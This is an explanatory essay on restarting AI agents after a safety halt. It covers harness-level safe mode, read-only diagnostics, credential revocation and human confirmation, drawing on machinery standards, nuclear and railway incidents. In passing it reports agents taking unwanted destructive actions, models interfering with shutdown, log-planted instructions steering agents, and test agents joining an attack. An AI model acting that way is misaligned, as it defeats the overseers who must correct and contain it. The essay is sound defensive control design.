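# Restarting an AI system after a safety halt: safe mode, read-only diagnostics and human confirmation

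## Halts, safe mode and resumption: what the words mean

A safety halt is a stop that a person or a program makes because an AI system's conduct may be unsafe. Somebody then has to decide whether the system runs again, from what state, and with what powers. Operators of presses, reactors, trains and spacecraft have long had procedures for such restarts. The matter became practical for AI once companies let language models work for hours or days with little supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a long-running model after the model took unwanted actions, changed the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. Words like "stopped", "paused" and "restarted" can each refer to several conditions, and what an operator can safely do next depends on which one applies.

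### How an agent runs

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions. On its own, the model turns text into text and retains nothing between calls. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) define an agent in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* as a system that selects and executes actions through a harness, the layer of software between the model and its environment.

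The harness and the model work in a loop. The harness sends the model a text containing the task, the standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request for an action such as reading a file or querying a database. The harness checks the request against its permissions, carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps. A single turn, meaning everything between a user's message and the reply, can include hundreds of tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

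So the model never touches the database itself. In *SkVM* (2026), a paper on moving agent skills between harnesses, the harness sits between the model and the outside world and dispatches every call. The harness also holds or controls the stored credentials, the keys and passwords that open the database or the mail server. An operator can therefore take away an agent's power to act by changing only the harness, and any safe mode for agents depends on this. In one common arrangement, however, the agent's code runs right next to the credentials, and blocking tool calls may then not be enough. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes this arrangement in order to argue against it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps code and credentials apart in its newer hosted service.

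Only what the harness keeps carries over between steps. The text it sends each time is the context, which grows with every exchange towards a fixed maximum, the context window. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this short-term memory and distinguishes it from a working scratchpad and from long-term memory in a database. When the context gets too long, a harness may compact it by cutting or summarising older parts, which can remove an instruction. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, warns that a limit stated by a user in conversation can be lost this way, and recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must hold. Errors also carry over, because a wrong belief in an agent's notes survives a stop as easily as a right one.

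An AI agent's behaviour depends on both its model and its harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) describes the agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, in which the model M proposes next steps and the harness H determines what the model sees, what it can do and how its state persists. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding benchmark on which the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The benchmark had only 50 tasks, so the model solved one task in the first harness and six in the second, and the exact ratio is unreliable. They also report that, in an evaluation OpenAI built after an incident in July 2026, the models' measured tendency to compromise systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt. This is OpenAI's own preliminary figure from a single test. But if the harness can change behaviour by anything close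 to that much, restarting the same model in a changed harness means starting a somewhat different system, and its good behaviour is only limited evidence about the old one.

### Who or what can halt it

A user can interrupt an agent, and an operator can halt one session or all of them. Metere's (2026) *enclawed*, a hardened gateway for AI assistants, gives the operator both kinds of halt, as well as a pause from which a session can continue and a final stop.

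A monitor is a program or model that watches an agent's actions and can halt it. OpenAI built one that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user. A harness may also count blocked actions. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking a person after three in a row or twenty in a session.

Refusing one action is less drastic than halting. In the design described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a blocked tool call comes back to the model with an instruction to look for a safer approach, and the run continues. Anthropic chose this because a mistaken refusal then leads to one retry, whereas a mistaken halt would end the session.

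A halt does not always take effect at once. In Metere's gateway, the agent's code checks between actions whether somebody has paused or stopped the session, because cutting a program off partway can leave shared data half changed. An action already under way therefore continues. An in-flight action is one that the harness had already sent or queued when the halt came and whose outcome is not yet settled. Queued actions can do a lot of damage if they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which the agent had queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of processors, but the automatic check flagged the commands before they ran.

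### Crashes, outages and planned pauses

A crash is a failure of the program itself. An outage is the loss of something the program depends on, such as the model provider or the network. A planned pause is a stop arranged in advance, such as for maintenance or to wait for an answer. Nobody has questioned what the agent was doing in any of these cases, so the natural response is to carry on from where it left off, and engineers build harnesses to do that without human help. The browser agent that Gertler and colleagues use as their illustration saves its state after each stage of research, retries failed page requests and resumes from its notes. Anthropic logs every model call, tool call and result separately from the environment where the code runs, and can reconstruct a run from that log.

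After a safety halt, the same machinery may repeat the action that prompted the halt, starting from the context that led to it.

Some stops are hard to classify as either a safety halt or an outage, such as when the monitor fails while the agent is working normally. Anthropic explains that Claude Code can have a server review its actions. If the server gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it, and after ten responses in a row without a verdict it can stop the turn. An outage causes this stop, but the reason for stopping is that nobody can tell whether the next action is safe. The remedy seems closer to that for an outage, since there may be no misconduct to investigate once the server is back.

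A false halt is a safety halt that happens when there is no fault. At first it calls for the same care as any other safety halt, because the person deciding whether to restart the system does not yet know it was false.

### Safe state, safe mode, reset and resumption

A safe state is one in which the stopped system does no further harm, even if nobody attends to it. Halting an agent does not guarantee a safe state. For example, if the agent has queued deletions for a separate program to carry out, that program continues deleting after the last call to the model.

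In safe mode, the system runs with restrictions: it can report and people can inspect it, but it cannot change anything outside itself. The term is also used in spaceflight, where a craft in safe mode suspends its mission and waits for instructions from the ground, and in personal computing, where a computer in safe mode loads only its essential parts so that the user can find a fault. The computing sense is looser than the one an operator needs after a safety halt, because the user can still delete programs and repair files.

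Claude Code's plan mode comes close to a system that is running but unable to act. The agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a proposal, while the harness blocks edits to the source code until the user approves the plan. Anthropic offers this as an ordinary way of working, not as a response to a halt. It notes that the block does not hold in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made available a mode that skips permission checks. Whether an agent can act therefore depends on its permissions at the time, which cannot be inferred from the name of the mode alone.

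Reset means clearing the stop signal, which allows work to resume later but does not restart it. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a catalogue summary of the standard on emergency stops, the stop must hold until someone deliberately resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. For example, when an operator releases the red button on a press, the press has been reset but has not resumed, and it stays still until someone gives a separate start command. On many lifts, however, pulling out the stop button puts the lift straight back into service.

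Resumption means letting the system act again without approval of each step. Some states fall between safe mode and resumption. When a Claude Code user approves a plan, the user can let the agent proceed in auto mode, with an automatic check on its actions, or approve every edit by hand. An agent that waits for a person to approve each edit is working again, but only auto mode counts as resumption. Commands in real products do not follow these distinctions closely. For example, the command that Metere calls "resume" lifts the pause and restarts the agent in a single step.

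A confirmation is an explicit, recorded act by an authorised person that permits a stated resumption. It must specify what the agent may now do, which a reset never does. The authorised person bases the confirmation on read-only diagnostics, which inspect logs, files and state without altering them. If the agent runs again, it may start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state. Loading a checkpoint restores only the agent's state, so it does not recover deleted records.

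### An agent halted partway through its work

Suppose a company's customer database has filled up with duplicate records, and an employee asks an agent to remove them. The agent's harness has credentials to delete customer records and send email. The agent compares the records, plans 10,000 deletions and starts deleting. After 3,000 deletions, a monitor halts the run because some of the deleted records may not have been duplicates. At that point, 40 more deletions are queued and one notification email has already been sent. The other 6,960 deletions exist only in the plan.

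Gertler and colleagues distinguish the sandbox, which limits what a process can reach, from permissions, which determine what it may do within those limits without asking. A process can carry out an unauthorised destructive operation while its sandbox stays intact, and a wrong deletion in the customer database would be a failure of that kind. Anthropic describes a similar case, adapted from its internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, the separate lines of work in a code repository. The agent matched a pattern against the branches on the remote server and issued a delete, though the user may have meant only the local ones. The request was vague and the action was hard to undo, which is roughly the situation of an agent told to remove duplicates.

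It is also possible that all 3,000 records were duplicates and the monitor was wrong.

The company's operator, the person responsible for the agent, now has to find out whether the 40 queued deletions will go through if nobody does anything, and whether the agent can restart just enough to show what it was doing, without being able to delete more. The operator also needs a way to check which of the 3,000 deletions, if any, were mistakes, without disturbing the evidence. Someone then has to decide whether the agent should continue from where it stopped, return to a checkpoint from before the first deletion, or start afresh, and, if it starts afresh, how to keep it from sending the email twice. The company also has to settle who may permit the remaining deletions, what that person must see first, and how long its records can stay half cleaned while someone checks.

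## Why clearing a stop should not return the power to act

The operator of the customer database can clear the halt signal in a second. If the 40 queued deletions then go through, clearing the signal has restarted the work without anyone deciding that it should. Machine builders faced the same problem long ago. Machinery standards separate reset from restart because a press that starts when somebody pulls out the stop button can crush whoever is reaching into it.

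### The rule for machines

Under IEC 60204-1, the international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, resetting the stop command "shall not restart the machinery but only permit restarting", as quoted in ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual*.

ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops, also covers the time between the stop and the reset. Under the preview text published by iTeh Standards, no start command may take effect on the stopped operations until a person has deliberately reset the stop. Without this rule, a control system could store a start command that arrived during the stop and carry it out after the reset, so the reset would in effect start the machine. The queued deletions pose the same problem in software. A harness that followed the rule would hold or discard them rather than run them merely because the halt had ended.

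ISO 13849-1, the standard on safety-related control systems, sets conditions for the reset itself. A manual from Phoenix Contact, a maker of industrial controllers, lists them: all the safety functions and protective equipment must be working, the operator must use a separate hand-operated device, and the reset must not itself cause movement or danger. The control system registers the reset when the operator releases the button, so a button wedged down does not trigger a reset.

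ISO 13850 also puts an inspection before the reset. Under a clause quoted by the switch manufacturer IDEC, a machine's instructions must include looking for the reason for the stop before releasing the device. The full order is therefore stop, inspect, reset, start. According to Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, a person may reset the stop only at the device where somebody triggered it. On a line of several machines, somebody therefore has to go to where the trouble was instead of clearing the stop from a distant control room.

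The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, makes the same rule law. Releasing an emergency stop only permits a restart, and after any stoppage a person must normally restart the machine by deliberately operating a control. Machines in automatic mode may restart without intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation, but the clause on releasing an emergency stop contains no such exception. This distinction seems right for AI agents too, because an operator can often tell in advance that an automatic restart after an outage is harmless, whereas after a safety halt nobody knows yet whether it would be.

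The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. An EU law simplifying the rules on AI amended it this summer but did not change that date, according to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. The European Commission must also add requirements for high-risk AI in machines by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The regulation defines "machinery" as an assembly with at least one moving part, so none of this covers the database agent, and the rule can only serve as a model for software agents.

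The machinery standards make stopping much easier than starting. Under ISO 13850, a single human action must trigger the emergency stop, and the person pressing the button should not have to weigh the consequences first. Designers accept that some of these stops will turn out to have been needless.

The rule requires a separate action to restart, which gives someone a chance to decide whether to restart but does not ensure that they decide well. The same worker can release the button and press start two seconds later without checking anything. IDEC points out that the standard does not require protection against unintended resets. Where several people enter a danger zone, IDEC recommends that each of them fit a personal padlock to the pressed switch, so that nobody can reset it while a colleague is still inside.

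### Salem, February 1983

A reactor trip is a rapid shutdown that the protection system triggers automatically when a reading leaves its permitted range. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term "anticipated transient without scram" (ATWS) for a foreseeable disturbance after which this system fails to shut the reactor down. The NRC's *Transmittal of NUREG-0977 Relative to the ATWS Events at Salem Generating Station* (1983) reports two such events at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, on 22 and 25 February 1983.

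On 22 February an operator happened to trip the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, according to an NRC evaluation. Because the reactor shut down, the staff did not notice that the automatic trip had failed, and they restarted the plant. Three days later the automatic trip failed again, and an operator again had to shut the reactor down by hand.

This time, NRC staff agreed to a restart only after examining the plant's equipment, operating procedures, training and management, and concluding that the underlying causes were known and resolved.

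The NRC then addressed every other plant in Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983). The first item is a post-trip review. Before restarting after an unscheduled shutdown, a plant's staff should fully understand what caused the shutdown and how the safety equipment responded. The NRC placed the programme and procedures for this review in its highest priority group and gave operating plants 120 days to report, under oath, how far they already complied. A plant could decline an item if it gave a safety justification. The NRC also expected that some plants would have to improve the computers or recorders that log the sequence of events, because the review depends on those records.

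It is easy to forget to ask how the safety equipment responded, and at Salem that was the question that mattered. If the staff had asked on 22 February only why the reactor needed to shut down, they could have found a correct answer, fixed the cause and restarted with a trip system that did not work. The database operator could make the same mistake by asking only why the agent chose those 3,000 records. The operator also has to ask why 3,000 deletions went through before the monitor reacted, and whether the halt reached everything it should have. If an employee had happened to interrupt the agent by hand just when a broken monitor should have acted, the log would record only that the run had stopped.

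The people who decided to restart the Salem reactor did not know that its automatic trip had failed. A rule requiring only a person's approval for a restart would have made no difference.

### Reset and continue on British railways

On 18 August 2006 a freight train passed a red signal by 35 metres at Purley, on the southern edge of London. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which automatically brakes a train that passes a fitted signal at red or approaches one too fast, stopped the train. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2007) found that the driver immediately reset the equipment and drove on without speaking to the signaller. The signaller had to turn another signal red, at Purley Oaks station, to stop the train again, and nobody was hurt.

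Railway people call it "reset and continue" when a driver resets the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) after it has applied the brakes, then drives on without contacting the signaller. The driver must stop and contact the signaller first, as the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) explained in its report on another train that had passed a red signal. The signaller controls the route ahead, which the driver knows very little about.

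*The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)*, a 2015 draft from the rail industry's Train Protection Strategy Group, counts 929 cases up to the end of 2014 in which TPWS stopped a train that had passed a signal at danger. The great majority of drivers followed the rule, but in 41 cases (4.4%) the driver reset and continued without permission, even though the halt was genuine.

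Drivers could reset the brakes and continue without the signaller's authority because the reset is in the cab and only a rule required them to get that authority first. Between 2007 and 2009, RSSB, the British rail safety body, developed cab panels to help drivers work out why the brakes had come on, in a project called *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research*. New trains were to get a panel with three indicator lights, at minimal extra cost. For trains already in service, the industry found the change not reasonably practicable and left the decision to each company, with driver training as the main alternative.

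The makers of a harness can enforce in code what the railway mostly leaves to the driver. The harness can block every tool call until someone other than the person who cleared the halt confirms the resumption. Metere's one-step "resume" command is closer to the railway's arrangement.

### The argument in four premises

Rules made for presses and trains do not carry over to AI agents automatically. An agent that tidies a database is not going to crush anybody, and a company may have thousands of agents running at once. The case for a human decision therefore needs an argument of its own, which goes roughly as follows:

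Premise 1: A safety halt is evidence of a fault.

Premise 2: The halted system is a poor judge of whether the fault is gone.

Premise 3: An informed person judges better.

Premise 4: The delay costs less than a repeated fault.

Conclusion: An informed person should decide whether the system gets back its power to act.

The argument needs all four premises. If a halt were no evidence of a fault, an automatic restart would be no riskier than letting any other run continue. If the halted system were a good judge of whether it was safe to restart, it could clear itself. Premises 1 and 2 are more general than the other two. Premise 3 depends on what the person can see, and Premise 4 depends on the stakes and how often halts occur, so each will hold in some deployments and fail in others.

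### How strong the evidence from a halt is

The obvious objection to Premise 1 is that monitors are often wrong. Suppose that 2% of an agent's runs contain a fault, that the monitor halts 90% of the faulty runs, and that it also halts 5% of the sound ones. These figures are an illustration, not measurements of any product. Out of 10,000 runs, 200 are faulty and the monitor halts 180 of them. The other 9,800 are sound, and it halts 490 of those by mistake. That makes 670 halts, and the chance that a halted run is faulty is

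180 / (180 + 490) ≈ 27%.

Although 73% of the halts are false, each one is strong evidence of a fault. A halt raises the probability that a run is faulty from 2% to 27%. Of the 9,330 runs that the monitor did not halt, only 20 are faulty, or about 0.2%, so a halted run is roughly 125 times as likely to contain a fault as one that was never halted. An operator who looks only at the share of false halts might wrongly conclude that a particular halt is nothing to worry about and that halted runs can restart on their own.

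The result is sensitive to the assumptions. In the table below the monitor always catches 90% of the faulty runs.

| Share of runs with a fault | Share of sound runs halted | Chance of a fault after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 27% |
| 2% | 1% | 65% |
| 2% | 20% | 8% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 67% |

If p is the share of runs that are faulty, d is the share of faulty runs that the monitor halts, and f is the share of sound runs that it halts, then the chance that a halted run is faulty is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). This is higher than p whenever d is higher than f. Premise 1 therefore fails only for a monitor that halts at least as large a share of sound runs as of faulty ones, and an operator with such a monitor should replace it. Where faults are very rare, as in the fourth row, a halted run is still probably sound, so the reason to have somebody check it has to be how bad a fault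 would be.

Restarting every halted run to see whether the monitor halts it again would let all 180 faulty runs act again before the monitor reacts. In the database example, the monitor took 3,000 deletions to react the first time. The policy might still be sensible for an agent that only drafts text. If the monitor's second decision were independent of its first, it would stop 162 of the 180 faulty runs again and miss 18. About 484 runs would go through without a second halt, and just under 4% of them would be faulty. But the two decisions are unlikely to be independent. A monitor that missed something once will probably miss it again if the agent restarts from the same state, and one that wrongly flagged a harmless action will probably flag it again.

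False halts cause delay, and they also change how people treat the next halt. The Train Protection Strategy Group considered altering the TPWS timers so that trains with weaker brakes would have to approach signals more slowly. It decided not to, partly because the drivers of those trains would meet more automatic stops, might lose faith in the system and might then reset and continue more often. This was the group's expectation, not a measured effect, but it is plausible, and it gives an operator a reason to want fewer false halts even if every halt deserves attention.

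### Whether a halted system can clear itself

The Purley driver passed a red signal because he mistook the adjacent line's green signal for his own. RAIB names the same mistaken assumption among the main causes of the reset, along with the driver's confusion and his poor understanding of TPWS. He must have thought the brakes had applied in error. He could override a correct stop without bad intentions because he still held the belief that had made the stop necessary.

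The main reason to accept Premise 2 is that a system with a faulty belief will use that belief to check itself. Suppose the database agent treats any two customers with the same name and postcode as one person. If asked whether its 3,000 deletions were correct, it will compare names and postcodes and conclude that they were, however many times it repeats the check. The argument from Purley holds even for a perfectly honest agent. An agent's account of what it did may also be unreliable, and in experiments some models have interfered with attempts to stop them.

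A good objection to this is that many faults lie outside the agent rather than in its beliefs. A credential has expired, a disk is full, or another team has loaded a damaged file into the database. The agent can test whether such a fault has gone away, and the test does not rely on the reasoning that went wrong. Requiring a person to check a disk that now has free space seems pointless. The EU's exception for machines in automatic mode is based on a similar idea.

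An expired credential or a full disk usually causes an outage, and nobody proposes to treat every outage as a safety halt. A damaged file is a harder case because it could lead an agent to delete the wrong records. The agent can check whether the file is now in order, but it cannot as easily determine whether the file caused the deletions. If the real cause was that the agent matches people by name and postcode, but it wrongly blames the file, it will find the file repaired, report that the fault is gone, and keep matching people the same way.

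The numbers from the previous calculation can illustrate how far to trust a passed self-check. Suppose that half of the 180 real faults are external, and that the agent's check detects all of these but misses every fault in the agent's own reasoning. If all 490 sound runs also pass, then 580 runs pass the check and 90 of them, about 16%, are faulty. That is lower than 27% but still nearly eight times the original 2%. If nine-tenths of the faults were external, only 18 of 508 passing runs would be faulty, or 3.5%, and the objection would be strong. The strength of the objection therefore depends mainly on the share of external faults, which will differ between an agent that copies files on a fixed schedule and one that decides for itself which customers are duplicates. An operator cannot learn that share from either Salem or Purley.

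The operator can still make use of the self-check. Under ISO 13849-1, a machine's control system checks its own safety functions, and the reset works only if they are all in order. The machine can therefore block its own restart, but passing the check does not start it. An agent's self-check can work the same way. If the agent reports that the fault is still there, it stays halted, and if it reports that the fault is gone, that report goes to the person who decides. Where the cause is clearly external, a small fixed program outside the agent can do the testing, so the halted system does not have to assess itself. Someone still has to confirm that the program tests for the right fault.

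## What safe mode permits and forbids

Safe mode lets a halted AI system run under a fixed list of what it may and may not do. Before deciding whether the customer-records agent should work again, people will probably want to ask it which records it meant to delete and why, and it has to run to answer. Spacecraft have used safe modes for decades because nobody can inspect a faulty probe near Saturn in person.

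### How a spacecraft waits for help

A spacecraft enters safe mode when its computer detects a condition that may mean damage or loss of control. It turns off nonessential systems, including the scientific instruments, but keeps temperature control, attitude control (which keeps the craft pointing the right way) and the radio receiver on. If the craft is no longer pointing the right way, it restores the correct orientation first, because a tumbling craft cannot keep its solar panels towards the Sun and may overheat, freeze or run down its batteries. It then waits for commands.

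Ground controllers bring a spacecraft out of safe mode by re-establishing contact, downloading the diagnostic data and switching the systems back on in sequence, which can take from hours to weeks. Some halts are false alarms, since a cosmic ray striking the electronics can produce a signal that looks like a fault. The craft still goes into safe mode, and people on the ground work out later that nothing was wrong.

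A spacecraft can also lose contact without any other sign of trouble, so engineers give it a command-loss timer that restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft responds as though its receiver has failed. It tries to restore contact, for instance by switching to backup equipment, or goes into safe mode, or does both.

An agent in safe mode could use a timer like a spacecraft's, in case the operator goes home and forgets about the agent. When the timer runs out, the harness should end the session and alert somebody else, and it should never give the agent more power because nobody answered. A spacecraft has to try things by itself when no command comes because nobody can reach it, but people can nearly always reach the computer that an agent runs on.

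Short-lived credentials already work a little like this, since they expire unless somebody renews them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends them in its interim advice on AI agents, published on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Similarly, when OpenAI's monitoring raises one of its most severe alerts, the company pauses the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Gulf News.

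### A permission list for an AI agent

Safe mode for an agent can forbid every action on the outside world, as in the table for the customer-records agent, because the agent's context is stored text that stays the same however long the agent waits. A spacecraft in safe mode, by contrast, has to keep acting to get the warmth and sunlight it needs to survive.

| Action | In safe mode | Reason | The customer-records agent |
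|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting its status | Permitted | The operator needs to know how far the work had got | Reports 3,000 deletions made, 40 queued and 6,960 planned |
| Reading chosen logs | Permitted | The logs help it explain what happened | Reads the deletion log, but not the mailbox or the stored passwords |
| Answering the operator | Permitted | Its answers may reveal a faulty belief | Explains that it matched customers by name and postcode |
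| Drafting a repair plan | Permitted | A draft changes nothing until somebody carries it out | Lists the records it would restore |
| Writing to files or databases | Forbidden | It might repeat the fault or overwrite evidence | Cannot delete a record, or put one back |
| Sending messages | Forbidden | Nobody can take back a message that someone has read | Cannot send a second notification, or an apology for the first |
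| Spending money | Forbidden | The company may not get the money back | Cannot order a data-recovery service |
| Starting other agents | Forbidden | A new agent might have powers that the halted one has lost | Cannot pass the remaining deletions to a helper |
| Scheduling later work | Forbidden | The job might run when nobody is watching any more | Cannot set the 6,960 deletions for midnight |
| Writing to long-term memory | Forbidden | A wrong belief would carry over into later sessions | Cannot save its matching rule for next time |
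| Changing its permissions or its monitor | Forbidden | It could then lift every other restriction | Cannot give itself back the right to delete |
| Leaving safe mode | Forbidden | It is a poor judge of whether its own fault is gone | Waits until an authorised person confirms |

The permission to read needs the most care, because an agent that can only read can still do damage. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, a consultant's summary of the same advice, points out that an agent can leak private data without any permission to write if it can see the data, take in content from outside and make outbound connections. Fetching a web page can also trigger a confirmation or a password reset. A safe mode that removed the delete tool but left the network open would therefore only partly serve its purpose.

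Heaton reports that the NCSC sorts agents into four levels of network access. At level 1 the agent can reach the whole internet, at level 2 only an approved list of destinations, and at level 3 only the service that runs its model. At level 4 it has no outside connection and the model runs inside the sandbox. Safe mode belongs at level 3 or 4. Level 3 is easier for a company that rents its model from a provider, but the provider then receives everything the agent reads, so the operator has to consider this when choosing which logs to give the agent.

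Logs can also mislead the agent. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) covers agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. It starts from the premise that these agents do not reliably distinguish instructions from data, so an attacker can change what an agent does next by planting a line in a log. In safe mode the agent has few ways to do harm, but it can still write a misleading summary or a subtly bad repair plan. Podala Narasimha concedes that only a careful reviewer can catch those.

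The same paper sorts an agent's tools into those that observe, those that propose and those that act. An agent may use the proposing tools without approval, even on live systems, because a person reviews the result. One of them opens a pull request, a formal proposal to change shared files. That seems too permissive just after a halt, since a pull request creates an entry in a shared system and in many companies starts automated tests. In safe mode, the draft plan should go only to the operator's screen.

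### Why the restrictions belong outside the model

The quickest way to impose the table would be to type it into the agent's prompt (its written instructions), which takes a few seconds and no engineering. But whether the agent stayed within the list would then depend on the model's judgement, which the halt has called into question.

Instructions also become less effective over time, even when the model is working properly. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent whose harness repeats reminders during long sessions because the effect of the opening instructions fades. Such instructions are the first of OpenDev's five safety layers. The others are, in order, limits on which tools the model can see, an approval system, checks inside the tools, and scripts that let a user block a tool call. Bui argues that no single safeguard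 is enough because the agent can run any command, overwrite files and start programs that keep running.

OpenDev's Plan Mode gives the agent only tools that read. The harness omits all other tools from the list it sends to the model, and does the same for sub-agents, which a main agent starts to handle part of a task. A model is unlikely to call a delete tool that isn't on its list, but the harness should still refuse such a call, because the tool's name may appear earlier in the session.

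Removing a tool, however, does not always prevent the agent from doing what the tool did. Suppose the operator removes the customer-records agent's delete tool but leaves it a command line for searching the logs. The agent could use the command line to connect to the database and delete records. If the operator has also withdrawn the agent's database credentials, the database refuses the connection, regardless of which tool the agent uses or what it believes it is doing. Withdrawing credentials is therefore the stronger measure for anything that requires a login. Removing tools restricts actions that need no login, such as starting a program on the same machine, and keeps the agent from making attempts that are bound to fail.

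Podala Narasimha takes this reasoning furthest by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent completely and asking which safeguards would still hold. Prompt instructions would not, so the paper treats them only as good practice. In its design, the agent's requests pass through a gateway that checks both the tool and the details of the request, and the cluster's own control server then checks any change again. The gateway has more information about the task. However, an agent with a stolen key could bypass the gateway but not the control server. The programs behind the gateway hold the passwords, so the agent never sees them.

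The paper doesn't report how often its design stops an attack or how much it slows the work. I don't expect measurements to reverse the preference for outside controls, because a database can reject a credential no matter how persuasive or confused the agent is. But they could well show how often people misconfigure those controls. Podala Narasimha lists flaws in the isolation software and inconsistent policies among the remaining risks, and Infosecurity Magazine reports an NCSC warning that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them.

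Withdrawing credentials is simple only if the agent has its own. If the agent logs in as the employee who asked for the clean-up, the operator must either lock that employee out or leave the agent with access. The database log would also show both the employee's and the agent's deletions under one name. The NCSC recommends a separate identity for each agent. Heaton explains that this is partly so that when something odd happens at two in the morning, the staff can tell which agent did it and switch off that one.

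The emergency stop in Podala Narasimha revokes the agent's identity, shuts the program down, cuts off its network and ends its sessions at the gateway. Safe mode can be built from nearly the same parts. The operator revokes the old identity and sessions, then starts the agent under a new identity that can read a few named logs and reach the model, with no other connections. The new identity should also be barred from reading stored secrets, as the paper's read-only roles are, because an agent that reads a password may gain whatever access the password gives.

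The instruction in the prompt is still useful, because an agent that knows it is in safe mode can focus on explaining what it did instead of trying one blocked tool after another. But the restrictions have to hold even if the agent ignores the instruction.

### Checking that the halt is complete

Putting one agent into safe mode may leave other parts of its work running. The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can always "pull the plug" and stop autonomous activity at once, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. This can require more than ending the agent's own program. Gulf News explains that the organisation may have to restrict network access and interrupt the links between its agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

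An agent cannot choose another step without the model, so cutting its link to the model is an effective way to halt it. The cut also reaches every sub-agent that uses the same link, including any that the operator does not know about. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) notes that some agents can create sub-agents by themselves, which makes this reach important. Safe mode also needs the model, so it is sensible to cut the link for everything, check that all activity has stopped, and then reopen the link for a single restricted session.

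A sub-agent's work can be hard to trace afterwards. According to Bui, OpenDev's harness saves the main agent's conversation but not its sub-agents' messages, so an operator who read only the saved conversation could miss much of what a sub-agent did to reach its result.

The cut also doesn't stop work that no longer needs the model, such as the 40 queued deletions. The program that carries them out uses its own database credentials, so somebody has to pause that program or hold its queue as well. What to do with the deletions afterwards depends on the state from which the agent restarts. The mail service may also be retrying a failed message, and a script that the agent started an hour ago may still be running.

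The operator should look for evidence in the systems that received the agent's instructions. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest that a problem has ended while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. The database's own log is a better guide. It showed 3,000 deletions at the halt, and if it shows 3,040 ten minutes later, queued deletions have run since then. A count that stays at 3,000 is encouraging, but at noon the log won't show a job set for midnight, so the operator also has to read the list of scheduled jobs. The operator can also try the agent's old credentials on a dummy record to check that the database refuses them.

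When an agent deals with other companies' systems, some of the evidence will be in their logs. Professional Security reports that the NCSC asks organisations to make it as easy as possible for outsiders to recognise where an agent's activity comes from. A supplier who can see that odd requests came from the company's agent can say whether those requests have stopped.

All this is difficult to work out for the first time during an incident. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. The article says the drill should cover agents working as a team, citing the July 2026 incident in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI test agents, which should have been working separately,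 took part in an attack on the software platform Hugging Face. Testing one agent at a time would give little evidence of whether such a group had stopped. The article also argues that agents should have no access at all until they pass. That condition is severe for an agent that drafts text but reasonable for one that can delete customer records.

### When standing still does harm

The table is based on the assumption that an agent does no harm by doing nothing. This is mostly true of the customer-records agent, because a half-cleaned database is inconvenient but not urgent, but it is not true of every system.

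Halting an agent may not produce a safe state, even if the agent then does only what the table permits. For example, an agent that decides how many servers a web shop needs might be halted at three in the morning, when two are enough. By nine the shop needs ten, so the two are overloaded and customers cannot pay.

Such a system needs a fallback controller, a simple separate program that keeps the essential function going by fixed rules. For the shop, the rule could be to run ten servers until somebody decides otherwise. This wastes money overnight, but it needs no judgement or language model. The fallback controller needs its own credentials, so that withdrawing the agent's does not disable it, and they should allow only the actions its rules require. The halted agent stays in safe mode while the controller runs.

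A spacecraft in safe mode falls back on attitude control, which can also fail. NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006 after the craft went into safe mode and settled at an angle to the Sun that overheated its batteries. A fallback therefore needs testing under the conditions in which it will have to take over. Sometimes no fallback is good enough. Cassini's controllers suppressed safe mode while the probe entered orbit around Saturn, because an interruption would itself have lost them most of the mission. If a company can tolerate neither stopping an AI agent nor having a fixed rule take over, it has a strong reason not to give the agent the job.

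Harm can also continue because of something the agent did before the halt. Suppose an agent has copied a customer file into a folder that anyone on the internet can open. The file stays there after the halt, and safe mode forbids the agent from removing it. The objection to the table is strongest here, because the agent could identify and remove the file in a second, while an engineer might take twenty minutes to find it.

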